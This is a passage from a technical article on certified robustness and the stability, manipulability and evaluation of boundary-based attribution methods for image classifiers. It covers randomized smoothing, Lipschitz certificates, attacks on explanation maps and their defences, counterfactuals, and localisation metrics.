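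The guarantee comes with somewhat lower accuracy. The transport-trained network classified 96% of cats and dogs correctly, compared with 98% for the ordinary network, and 67% of ImageNet images, compared with 75%. Doubling the number of parameters raised the ImageNet figure to 70%. Training took three to six times as long, but running the trained network takes about as much computation as running the ordinary one.

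### Certification in 2025 and 2026

Speed is now the main practical difference between Lipschitz certificates and randomized smoothing. Massena and colleagues built 1-Lipschitz-style networks that segment street scenes and certify images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in less than 0.1 seconds. In their tests, certification was about 600 times faster than with smoothing, and the certificates were comparable. Their bound is deliberately pessimistic and can leave a wide gap between R and ρ, because it assumes that an attacker can produce any change in the outputs that the Lipschitz constant allows.

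Randomized smoothing works with any architecture, but certifying one input may take 100,000 runs of the network. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) estimate that Cohen and colleagues' procedure would need more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 ImageNet images. They instead train a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean image. Before applying the radius formula, they subtract a safety offset calibrated once on held-out images. A single run replaces up to 10,000 noisy ones, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of that of fixed-budget sampling. After about 100,000 inputs, the compute saved equals the compute used to prepare the training data.

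The fast radius is a weaker guarantee than the sampled one. Its stated confidence is an average over inputs from the same distribution as the calibration images, so it doesn't cover an input that an attacker chose because the second network overestimates the vote share there. The second network is differentiable, so computing the gradient of its predicted radius would take very little compute. But calibration controls only the radius, and a network can predict the radius accurately at every test image while its gradient points in the wrong direction.

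## Do boundary-based attributions stay the same when the input changes slightly?

A certified radius guarantees that the decision stays the same, but not that the attribution does. In the two-boundary example, moving the input from (0.99, 0) to (1.01, 0) leaves the decision unchanged and lowers ρ only from 1 to 0.99. But the boundary on the right is now closer than the one above, so the nearest boundary point changes from (0.99, 1) to (2, 0). Both methods then move all the credit from feature 2 to feature 1, with BSM changing from (0, −4) to (−0.5, 0) and BIG from about (0, 0.5) to (0.5, 0).

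Attribution stability is how little an attribution changes when the input changes slightly. Wang and colleagues distinguish it from the robustness of the prediction and measure it by λ, the largest change in the attribution per unit of distance. At (0.99, 0), the switch is 0.007 away and changes BSM by 4.03, so λ is at least 570 for any neighbourhood that includes the switch.

The saliency map is (−0.5, 0) at both inputs, but it isn't always more stable than BSM. When the input moves from (0, 0.74) to (0, 0.76), the saliency map changes from (−0.5, 0) to (0, −4), while BSM stays at (0, −4). The saliency map jumps when the input enters another linear region, and BSM jumps when another boundary becomes the nearest.

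BIG also has a source of instability that IG lacks. Wang and colleagues present BIG as a solution to IG's sensitivity to the baseline. For example, IG highlights more of a dog in a photograph when the baseline is the opposite colour to the dog. BIG removes the need to choose a baseline, but its baseline moves with the input and can jump. With a fixed baseline of (−1, −1), IG on m changes only from (−0.995, 0) to (−1.005, 0) between the two inputs. But IG can jump in other cases. For min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0), it gives (0, 0.99) at (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 0) at (0.99, 1).

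### Where the nearest boundary point jumps

The boundary distance ρ itself changes continuously with the input. One path from x to the boundary goes through a neighbouring input z and then to the boundary point nearest to z, so ρ(x) ≤ ‖x − z‖ + ρ(z). The same holds with x and z exchanged, so the two distances differ by at most ‖x − z‖.

The direction to the boundary, by contrast, can change abruptly. De Fazio and Miranda (2025), in *Heat content asymptotics for sets with positive reach*, collect the standard results that the nearest point changes continuously wherever it is unique and that ρ has a gradient at exactly those inputs. The direction therefore jumps where the graph of ρ has a crease. In the two-boundary example, the crease is the line x₂ = x₁ − 1, where both boundaries are equally far away.

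The distance to the second-nearest boundary, ρ₂, shows how close a switch might be. A perturbation changes each of the two distances by at most its own length, so no perturbation shorter than (ρ₂ − ρ)/2 can reverse their order. At (0, 0) this bound is 0.5. The crease is 0.71 away, still closer than the decision boundary at 1. The perturbation (0.52, −0.52) has length 0.74 and makes the boundary on the right the nearest, at a distance of 1.48. BSM changes completely, even though changing the decision now takes a larger perturbation than before.

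Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, note that the inputs exactly on a crease have zero volume, but warn that this doesn't remove the problem, because every input near a crease has close neighbours with a very different explanation. Such inputs can be common. If the predicted class's region is a cube and the inputs are spread evenly inside it, about 59% of them are closer to a crease than to the decision boundary, in any number of dimensions from two upwards.

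A better attribution method can't always avoid the jump. Fokkema and colleagues study explanations that show people how to change a decision. They call an attribution recourse sensitive if, whenever there is an acceptable input within a distance δ, it points towards one. They prove that for any way of measuring what the user wants, some continuous model has no attribution that is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

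Suppose the decision changes at two parallel boundaries, x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1, and the user can move by up to 1.5. At x₁ = −0.9 only the left boundary is within range, so the attribution must point left, and at x₁ = 0.9 it must point right. If the attribution changes continuously, its first component is zero somewhere in between. At that point it runs parallel to the boundaries, so following it never reaches either one, although both are within range.

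Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning a set of directions instead of one. In the two-boundary example, an explanation could list both boundaries with their distances, which would change only from 1 and 1.01 to 1 and 0.99. They also argue that a correct direction matters more than a stable one when the purpose is to change the decision. By that standard, BSM is right at both (0.99, 0) and (1.01, 0), and the jump between them accurately reflects the classifier.

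### A bound for curved boundaries

Away from creases, the nearest point still moves with the input, and the reach of the boundary limits how fast. Herbert Federer introduced reach in 1959. The reach of a set is the largest number r such that every point closer to the set than r has a unique nearest point in it. Here the set is the rival region, which consists of all inputs that don't get the predicted class, together with the boundary.

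For two inputs x and z whose distances to this region are at most ρ, with ρ less than r, Federer's bound is

‖x′ − z′‖ ≤ r/(r − ρ) × ‖x − z‖.

The proof is short. Rataj and Zajíček (2016), in *On the structure of sets with positive reach*, list an inequality that limits how far the set can bulge towards x near x′:

(z′ − x′)·(x − x′) ≤ ρ‖z′ − x′‖² / (2r).

The same inequality holds with x and z exchanged. Adding the two and rearranging gives

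(1 − ρ/r) ‖z′ − x′‖² ≤ (z′ − x′)·(z − x).

The right-hand side is at most ‖z′ − x′‖ × ‖z − x‖, and dividing by ‖z′ − x′‖ gives the bound.

The bound depends only on the ratio of ρ to r. The nearest point can move at most twice as far as the input when ρ is half the reach and at most ten times as far when ρ is nine tenths of it, and this factor grows without limit as ρ approaches r. Fokkema and colleagues give the example of a circle, which attains the bound. If the predicted class fills a circle of radius 1, the nearest boundary point to x is x/‖x‖. A step of 0.01 perpendicular to the radius turns the normal by 1.1° when ρ is 0.5 and by 5.7° when ρ is 0.9. At the centre, where it takes the largest step to change the prediction, every boundary point is equally near, so the nearest point does not give a unique direction.

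So where a boundary curves around the input, greater robustness comes with a less stable direction. If the rival region is convex, its reach is infinite and the nearest point never moves farther than the input does. Adversarial training made the average ρ about nine times as large in Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, so r would have to grow as much to keep the bound the same. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training also flattens boundaries, which should increase r, but even flat boundaries can have a small reach if they are close together. The two parallel boundaries above are perfectly flat and 2 apart, so their reach is only 1.

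ReLU networks usually have a reach of zero, because inputs just inside a corner of the predicted class's region have two nearest points. But the proof needs the reach only near x′ and z′, so a local version can still apply. In the two-boundary example, the local reach at (0, 1) is 1.41, the distance from there to the crease. For inputs near (0, 0), the nearest point therefore moves at most about 3.4 times as far as the input. At (0.99, 1) the local reach is 0.71, which is less than ρ, so the bound doesn't apply to the input (0.99, 0). No useful bound could apply there, because the nearest point switches only 0.007 away from that input.

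A stable nearest point doesn't guarantee a stable BSM, because the gradient of m can jump from one boundary point to the next. With the margin max{1 − x₁, 1 − x₂}, the rival region is convex, so x′ never jumps. But BSM is (0, −1) when x′ is on one edge, (−1, 0) on the other, and undefined at the corner. The displacement x − x′ turns gradually as the input moves around the corner, though it turns quickly if the input is close to the corner. For this reason, *Optimal Polynomial Admissible Meshes on Some Classes of Compact Subsets of ℝᵈ* (2013) bounds how fast this direction changes only for distances between some positive minimum and the reach.

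### Instability from the search

All of this assumes that the search finds the nearest point. Real searches are approximate, and many are random, so an attribution can change even when the input doesn't. At (0, 0), where one random start within a radius of 1.1 finds the upper boundary about one time in ten, two independent runs give different BIG attributions about 18% of the time. If each run keeps the closest result of 20 starts, it still misses the upper boundary about 12% of the time, and two runs disagree 21% of the time. With 50 starts, disagreement falls to about 1%.

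AGI also samples its 20 false classes at random. On ImageNet, two samples of 20 from 999 classes share 0.4 classes on average, so two runs usually compare the image with entirely different alternatives. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but doesn't make it stable when the input changes.

A poor search can also make an attribution look more stable. MFABA and AGI both follow the gradient to the right-hand boundary from (0.99, 0) and from (1.01, 0), so they give all the credit to feature 1 in both cases. At (0.99, 0), this is the wrong boundary if the aim is to explain the nearest one.

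Wang and colleagues define attribution robustness, but their experiments compare different methods on the same image and don't measure how much BIG, BSM or AGI attributions change when the image changes slightly. A direct test would have to repeat the search on each unchanged image as well, to separate the effect of the perturbation from the randomness of the search.

### Attacks on attribution maps

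For other gradient-based methods there is direct evidence, and it shows that an attacker can choose the explanation. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, look for a perturbed image x̃ that minimises

‖h(x̃) − h_target‖² + γ ‖g(x̃) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the attribution map, g is the network's output and γ sets how strictly the output must stay the same. The target can be the map of an unrelated image. In one example, a picture of a dog gets the explanation of a cat.

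Minimising this by gradient descent requires the slope of the attribution, which in a ReLU network is zero almost everywhere. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a softplus of sharpness β during the search, then test the result on the original network. They attacked six methods, including saliency maps and IG, on a VGG-16, using 100 ImageNet images for each method. The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets, and the perturbations were hardly visible. The predicted class never changed, and the outputs typically changed by only about 0.001. Completeness does not prevent such attacks, because an attack on IG can move credit between pixels without changing the total.

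*Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces such attacks to jumps in the gradient between the linear regions of a ReLU network, and says the resulting change in the map can be arbitrarily large. That claim is too strong for the saliency map of a fixed network, because the gradients at two points can differ by at most twice the score's Lipschitz constant.

For softplus networks, Dombrowski and colleagues prove a bound on how much the unit gradient can change between two inputs with the same output. The change is at most the largest curvature of the surface of equal output multiplied by the distance between the inputs along that surface. This curvature is at most a constant times the softplus parameter β, so a smaller β gives a tighter bound. The result gives no bound for ReLU networks, which are the limit of softplus networks as β goes to infinity.

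This suggests a defence, β-smoothing, which computes the explanation with a softplus network with β around 1 and makes the prediction with the original network. Lowering β recovered the original maps from manipulated images, and so did SmoothGrad with enough noise. The maps from both methods were substantially harder to manipulate when the attack targeted them directly. β-smoothing takes one gradient computation, compared with 10 to 50 for SmoothGrad.

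The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) reports that recent research traces manipulated explanations to features of the network, such as non-smooth decision boundaries, rather than to the attribution methods. This is only partly right for boundary-based methods, because BSM's attribution switches halfway between two parallel boundaries even though neither boundary has a corner.

Smoothing the gradient at x′ doesn't prevent a switch, because x′ itself still jumps. Averaging BSM over noisy copies of the input does help, if the search is run separately for each copy. With noise of standard deviation 0.2, the average in the two-boundary example changes only from (−0.24, −2.06) at (0.99, 0) to (−0.26, −1.94) at (1.01, 0). The average is stable, but it combines attributions from both boundaries and isn't normal to either.

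Robust training should also make the jumps smaller, though the evidence is indirect. Between two neighbouring inputs, BSM can turn by at most twice its angle to the saliency map, plus any turn in the saliency map itself. If the saliency map hardly changes, the average angles from Wang and colleagues' cosines give a limit of about 112° in the standard CIFAR-10 network and 36° in the robust one, and 88° and 60° on ImageNet. These limits use averages, and images near a switch probably have larger angles than most.

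### Certifying the map pixel by pixel

Smoothing can also provide a guarantee of robustness. Earlier certificates covered the map as a whole, for instance by giving a minimum number of the k most important pixels that would stay the same. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) certifies each pixel separately.

They first reduce the attribution map to two labels, 1 for the top K% of pixels and 0 for the rest. They then add Gaussian noise to the image 100 times, with standard deviation σ = 0.15, and compute the labels for each copy. If a pixel has the same label in more than a share τ = 0.75 of noisy copies, with 99.9% confidence, the method certifies that label. Otherwise it abstains. By the argument behind randomized smoothing, a certified label stays the same for every perturbation of ℓ2 length below

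R = σΦ⁻¹(τ) = 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10.

Raising τ to 0.95 would increase R to 0.25, but Anani and colleagues found that no method then had any certified pixels. They used too few samples to reach this threshold. Even if all 100 copies agree, the share can only be shown to exceed 0.933 at 99.9% confidence.

They tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet networks, using 100 images. For maps computed at the input layer of a ResNet-18, almost no pixels were certified with saliency maps or IG. The best methods were RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records the change in the output, and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which passes the score back through the network layer by layer. They did not test BIG, AGI or MFABA.

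A map can have a high share of certified pixels without being informative, because a map that always marked the same pixels would have every pixel certified. At the network's final layer, saliency maps had one of the highest certified shares, but they showed an almost constant grid pattern and located objects no better than chance.

The certificate applies to the majority label over noisy images, so it doesn't guarantee the raw attribution or the size or sign of any value. An R of 0.10 is less than a fifth of the average boundary distance that Wang and colleagues measured for a standard ImageNet ResNet50. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a length of about 58, so the labels come from images much farther from the input than the perturbed images the certificate covers.

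The procedure works with any attribution method, including BSM. In the two-boundary example with K = 50, each input has one feature labelled 1. At (0, 0), that is feature 2 in practically every noisy copy, so the method certifies both labels. With exact probabilities instead of samples, the certified radius would equal the distance to the crease, 0.71. At (0.99, 0), feature 2 is labelled 1 in only 52% of the copies, and the method correctly abstains on both features, because the labels switch only 0.007 away. For BIG, the same certificate would take 100 boundary searches per image.

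## Can a boundary-based attribution show where a model is vulnerable?

An attribution can be perfectly stable even when a small perturbation would change the model's decision. A boundary-based map can show each feature's share of the smallest perturbation that would change the decision, but the distance ρ is needed to show how small that perturbation is.

### What normalising the map removes

For a linear margin with gradient g, the displacement x − x′ is ρn and the gradient is ‖g‖n. BIG multiplies the two feature by feature. Since ρ‖g‖ equals m(x),

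BIGᵢ(x) = ρnᵢ × ‖g‖nᵢ = m(x) × nᵢ².

In the linear example this is 10 × (0.36, 0.64). The squares 0.36 and 0.64 add up to 1, so each feature gets a fixed share of the margin, and only the total depends on the input.

Heatmaps usually don't show the sum of the attributions. Wang and colleagues normalise their maps for display, and a common way to do this is to divide by the largest absolute value. That turns (3.6, 6.4) into (0.56, 1). Replacing −5 with −14 in the earlier margin gives a BIG of (0.36, 0.64), which also becomes (0.56, 1). The two heatmaps are identical, though ρ is 2 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

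Squaring also removes the signs, which BSM keeps. The margin 3x₁ − 4x₂ − 5 has the same BIG at (5, 0) as the linear example, but its smallest perturbation raises feature 2 instead of lowering it. On an image, that would mean brightening a pixel rather than darkening it.

Printing ρ beside the map restores much of the missing information. If the boundary is flat and a region of the image holds a share s of the total attribution, the distance to the boundary is ρ/√s when only that region may change and ρ/√(1 − s) when only the rest of the image may change. For feature 2 in the linear example, these distances are the 2.5 and 3.33 found earlier, and they fall to 0.25 and 0.33 when ρ is 0.2.

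A decision can be easy to overturn even if no part of the image is especially vulnerable. Suppose the normal has equal components in all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, and ρ is 0.548, the average that Wang and colleagues found for a standard ResNet50. The smallest perturbation that overturns the decision changes each value by 0.0014. A perturbation confined to 1% of the image has to be ten times as long and changes each value there by 0.14. A perturbation confined to a single value would have to change it by 213, on a scale from 0 to 1. The heatmap would correctly be uniform, but it would not show that the decision is easy to overturn.

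### Does the map only repeat the attack?

Let the smallest perturbation be δ = x′ − x. For a linear margin, BIGᵢ is m(x)δᵢ²/ρ², so the normalised map can be computed from δ without another gradient. The map contains less information than δ because it loses the signs of the components and the length of the vector. In a nonlinear network, BIG adds information that δ lacks, because it multiplies each −δᵢ by the average slope along the path.

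Someone worried about a decision's fragility wants to know the smallest change that would overturn it, so a boundary-based map is useful to them even if, as one could object, it explains an attack and not the decision. In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020) hold that small perturbations of important features should easily change the prediction. They worry about "adversarial artifacts", features that are vulnerable but mean nothing to a person, but they add that the regions most open to attack may still be meaningful.

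The reply seems right for questions about vulnerability, because an artefact is useful information to someone defending a model. It is weaker for someone who wants to know what in the photograph made the network answer "dog", because the easiest way to change that answer may have little to do with the evidence for it.

### Adversarial example or counterfactual explanation?

A counterfactual explanation describes a similar input that would have received a different decision. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who would have succeeded with a €5,000 higher salary and one fewer outstanding loan. She might also succeed by declaring two more pets than she has, which is an attack. Searching for an input close to x that the model classifies differently is an optimisation problem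 that can produce both the explanation and the attack.

Researchers disagree about whether counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are different kinds of object. According to Freiesleben, Wachter and colleagues, who brought counterfactual explanations to machine learning in 2017, described an adversarial example as "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, also hold that the two are formally equivalent. They argue that the difference is semantic, since a change of salary is meaningful to an applicant in a way that a change to a thousand pixel values is not to a viewer.

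Freiesleben counters that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. If a classifier is always right, the closest image to a handwritten 3 that it classifies differently might be a 9 that looks much like the 3. That 9 is a counterfactual, but it isn't an adversarial example because the classifier labels it correctly. Freiesleben also requires a counterfactual to be the closest input with a different classification, whereas an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker.

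The second condition matters for explanation. Suppose a rejected loan applicant's closest alternative differs only in salary, and a slightly more distant one also differs in gender. Presenting the more distant one would make gender look like a cause of the rejection even if the model ignores gender.

By these definitions, an exact nearest boundary point x′ is a counterfactual (ignoring the tie on the boundary). If the original image was classified correctly and x′ still looks the same to a person, x′ is also an adversarial example. If the original was classified wrongly, crossing the boundary may correct the mistake, and then x′ is not an adversarial example even though an attack found it. The endpoints of AGI and MFABA need not be counterfactuals in Freiesleben's sense, since neither method looks for the closest one. The same is true of DeepFool's point near (2, 0) in the two-boundary example.

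Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compare the algorithms themselves. Wachter and colleagues' method minimises

(f(x′) − s)² + λ × distance(x, x′),

where f is the score, s the score to reach and λ the weight on staying close. For a linear score with s = 0, Pawelczyk and colleagues show that this method, DeepFool and the CW attack can all return the same point, given suitable settings. In the linear example that point is (3.8, −1.6). The setting they print for λ is slightly off, though. Put into their own formula, it stops the search where the margin is still 0.4, and exact agreement requires λ to approach zero.

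They also ranked features by how much each method perturbed them and compared the rankings, using neural networks trained on two tabular datasets, one about bail decisions and one about income. The average rank correlation between Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals and the DeepFool or CW perturbations was 0.92 to 0.97. It was 0.98 to 1.00 between a counterfactual method and an attack that both search within a generative model to return realistic inputs. The correlation was only 0.63 to 0.74 between a method restricted in this way and one that was not.

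So the set of allowed changes affected the result more than the method's purpose did. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether anyone wants counterfactual explanations to resemble adversarial examples. With BSM and BIG, the resemblance results from the search, which allows any small change to any pixel. Their maps can accurately show an image network's weaknesses without helping people understand what a different object would look like. The 1-Lipschitz networks trained with optimal transport are a partial exception, because following their gradient across the boundary can produce a recognisable change.

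### The localisation test

Wang and colleagues judged attributions by whether they fall on the object. They used the same 1,500 ImageNet images as in their gradient comparison, none of which has a bounding box (the rectangle around the object) that fills 80% or more of the picture. They scored each map in four ways:

- Localisation is the number of pixels inside the box with positive attributions, divided by the number of pixels that are in the box, have positive attributions, or both.
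- Energy Game is the measure quoted earlier, the share of positive attribution inside the box.
- Positive Percentage is the positive part of the attribution inside the box, as a share of its total absolute size there.
- Concentration rises when the attribution inside the box gathers around its own centre.

Each cell gives the average for the standard ResNet50, then for the ℓ2-robust one.

| Method | Localisation | Energy Game | Positive Percentage | Concentration |
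|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.74 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 4.35 / 5.03 |
| BSM | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 3.88 / 4.12 |
| Saliency map | 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.47 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 3.92 / 4.10 |
| IG | 0.34 / 0.33 | 0.50 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.65 | 3.97 / 4.37 |
| AGI | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.48 / 0.64 | 0.58 / 0.88 | 4.01 / 4.32 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.34 / 0.34 | 0.55 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 4.06 / 4.23 |

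BIG is first or within 0.01 of first in every column. BSM does no better than the saliency map. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that a single piece of boundary isn't enough.

Two of the four measures, Positive Percentage and Concentration, don't test localisation because they ignore everything outside the box. A map could put nearly all its attribution on the background and still score well. BIG also has a built-in advantage on Positive Percentage. For a linear margin its values are never negative, so it scores a perfect 1 wherever the box is.

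The Localisation column is hard to interpret because the comparison includes no random or uniform map as a baseline. If a box covers a share u of the image, random noise with half its values positive scores about u/(1 + u) on Localisation and u on Energy Game. The standard network's saliency map scores about what noise would if the boxes covered a little under half the image. Its Localisation score of 0.33 corresponds to u = 0.49, and its Energy Game score of 0.47 to u = 0.47. On that estimate, the saliency map and BSM do no better than noise in the standard network. A map that gave every pixel the same positive value would score about 0.48 on Localisation, well above BIG.

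On the remaining metric, Energy Game, BIG scores 0.74 on the robust network, clearly above both the estimated chance level and IG's 0.65. Its score of 0.54 on the standard network is a modest gain.

In the standard network, saliency maps that agree more closely with BSM tend to score higher on Localisation and Energy Game. Agreement is the negative ℓ2 distance between the two maps. The table shows the correlations between agreement and these scores, alongside those for IG.

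| Pair | Localisation | Energy Game | Positive Percentage | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map and BSM | 0.40 | 0.46 | −0.19 | 0.07 |
| IG and BIG | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| IG and AGI | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.03 |

The highest correlation, 0.46, accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between images. Object size could produce part of this correlation. Localisation and Energy Game scores both rise with box size, even when the attribution is noise, and a network may well have steadier gradients on images with a large, clear object. Positive Percentage doesn't depend on box size in this way, and its correlations are weak. Subtracting each box's share of the image from the Energy Game score would be a simple way to check for this effect.

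### Why a bounding box is not evidence of reliance

In the two-boundary example, Energy Game can give a higher score to the map that misses the model's main weakness. Suppose feature 1 belongs to the object and feature 2 to the background. BIG from the true nearest boundary is (0, 1), which scores 0, while BIG from DeepFool's more distant boundary is (1, 0), which scores 1.

Real networks may often be in this position. Freiesleben summarises work by Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who trace adversarial examples to patterns in the training data that predict the label well but that people don't use and small perturbations can alter. A model that relies on such patterns may be using faint texture in the background or on the dog. If the texture is on the dog, the attribution falls inside the box, as it would if the model used the ears or legs, so a box score can't be used to distinguish the two.

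Wang and colleagues call it "naive" to assume, as Positive Percentage does, that everything in the box is relevant. They also expect networks to learn some spurious features. For locating objects, they recommend methods based on a network's later layers, which generally score higher. They recommend gradient-based maps for debugging. This advice is sensible, but it weakens the case for using box scores to rank gradient-based maps.

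Changing the image and checking the label gives better evidence. Wang and colleagues did this with a photograph of a black dog and a white dog that the network labels "Labrador retriever". BIG puts most weight on the black dog, while IG with a black baseline also puts weight on the white one. The label changed to "English foxhound" when they removed the black dog but stayed the same when they removed the white one. This supports BIG, but it is only one image, and erasing a dog is a far larger change than the perturbations that define ρ.

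### Scoring features by how hard the decision is to change

Hsieh and colleagues measure how much a model relies on a set of features S with Robustness-S, the size of the smallest perturbation to those features alone that changes the model's decision. If the features selected by an explanation are the important ones, Robustness-S should be small for them and large for the set of all other features, because perturbing only the others leaves the important ones fixed.

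For a flat boundary in ℓ2, these two distances are the earlier ρ/√s and ρ/√(1 − s). For any set size, choosing the features with the largest BIG values therefore gives the best possible result on both tests. The approaches differ when there is more than one boundary. In the two-boundary example, Robustness-S is 1 for feature 2 and 2 for feature 1, so it measures both weaknesses. BIG gives feature 1 a value of zero, which wrongly implies that no perturbation could change the decision if feature 2 were held fixed.

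Hsieh and colleagues build an explanation by adding features to a set S one at a time. Their preferred version, Greedy-AS, estimates how much each candidate contributes alongside random groups of other features, because two features can have little effect separately but change the prediction together. They estimate distances with PGD, which gives upper bounds, and reset the features outside S after every step.

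The table gives the area under the curve as the set of top-ranked features grows, averaged over 100 examples per dataset. The first number is for attacks on all the other features (higher is better), and the second is for attacks on only the top-ranked features (lower is better).

| Ranking | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 98.0 / 82.8 | 31.6 / 44.0 |
| Saliency map | 88.0 / 91.7 | 27.1 / 45.5 |
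| IG | 86.0 / 92.0 | 26.0 / 46.3 |
| Counterfactual (Wachter and colleagues) | 69.9 / 102.8 | 27.1 / 46.1 |
| Random | 64.4 / 193.8 | 18.0 / 56.1 |

Greedy-AS scores best, as expected, because it optimises these measures. The counterfactual row is more informative about boundary-based methods, which Hsieh and colleagues didn't test. On MNIST, holding the counterfactual's top features fixed protects the decision only slightly better than holding random ones fixed. This is probably because a counterfactual describes one way across the boundary, and blocking it leaves others open. BIG is open to the same problem because it relies on a single boundary point.

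Neither holding single features fixed nor perturbing them one at a time is enough alone. With the margin min{1 − x₁, 1 − x₂} at (0, 0), raising either feature by 1 changes the decision. Holding one fixed makes no difference because the other can still be raised, so a score based only on fixing single features assigns no importance to either. With max{1 − x₁, 1 − x₂}, both features must change, so perturbing only one cannot change the decision.

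Greedy-AS is also very slow. In *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022) say it needs more than 50,000 attacks per explanation. They also object that a failed attack doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists. Their method, EVA, uses proven bounds instead of attacks. It first bounds how far another class's score can rise above the predicted class's score within a radius ε, a quantity they call the adversarial overlap. It then repeats this with a group of features held fixed, and the drop in the overlap is the group's importance.

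In the linear example with an ℓ∞ radius of 1, the overlap is −3, which proves that the decision can't change. The overlap falls to −6 with feature 1 fixed and to −7 with feature 2 fixed. EVA subtracts each of these from −3, which gives (3, 4). Changing the constant to −14 raises the overlap to 6, so the decision can change, but EVA is still (3, 4) because the subtraction cancels the margin. Readers therefore need the overlap alongside EVA's map, for the same reason they need ρ alongside BIG's.

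EVA also bounds the two scores separately, so it misses changes that cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. For the earlier classifier with scores 3x₁ + 10x₂ and 6x₂ + 5, it gives (3, 16) instead of (3, 4). Bounding the margin directly would avoid this.

On a small MNIST network, EVA produced 500 explanations in 1.29 seconds, compared with 335 seconds for Greedy-AS, and had the best insertion and deletion scores of the methods tested. On attacks restricted to the top-ranked features, where lower scores are better, EVA scored 0.069, between Greedy-AS at 0.061 and the plain saliency map at 0.071. Fel and colleagues point out that Greedy-AS has an advantage on this measure because both use PGD. Tighter bounds improved EVA's scores considerably.

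Each overlap is a proven upper bound, but the difference between two such bounds does not bound the true drop. The radius for MNIST and CIFAR-10 was 0.5, which is half the full range if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and about 16 times the usual limit of 8/255. A map computed at that radius may be a poor guide to the effects of small perturbations. For ImageNet, Fel and colleagues estimate the range of the penultimate layer's outputs by sampling and prove bounds only for the part of the network after that layer, so the analysis can miss perturbations that were not sampled.
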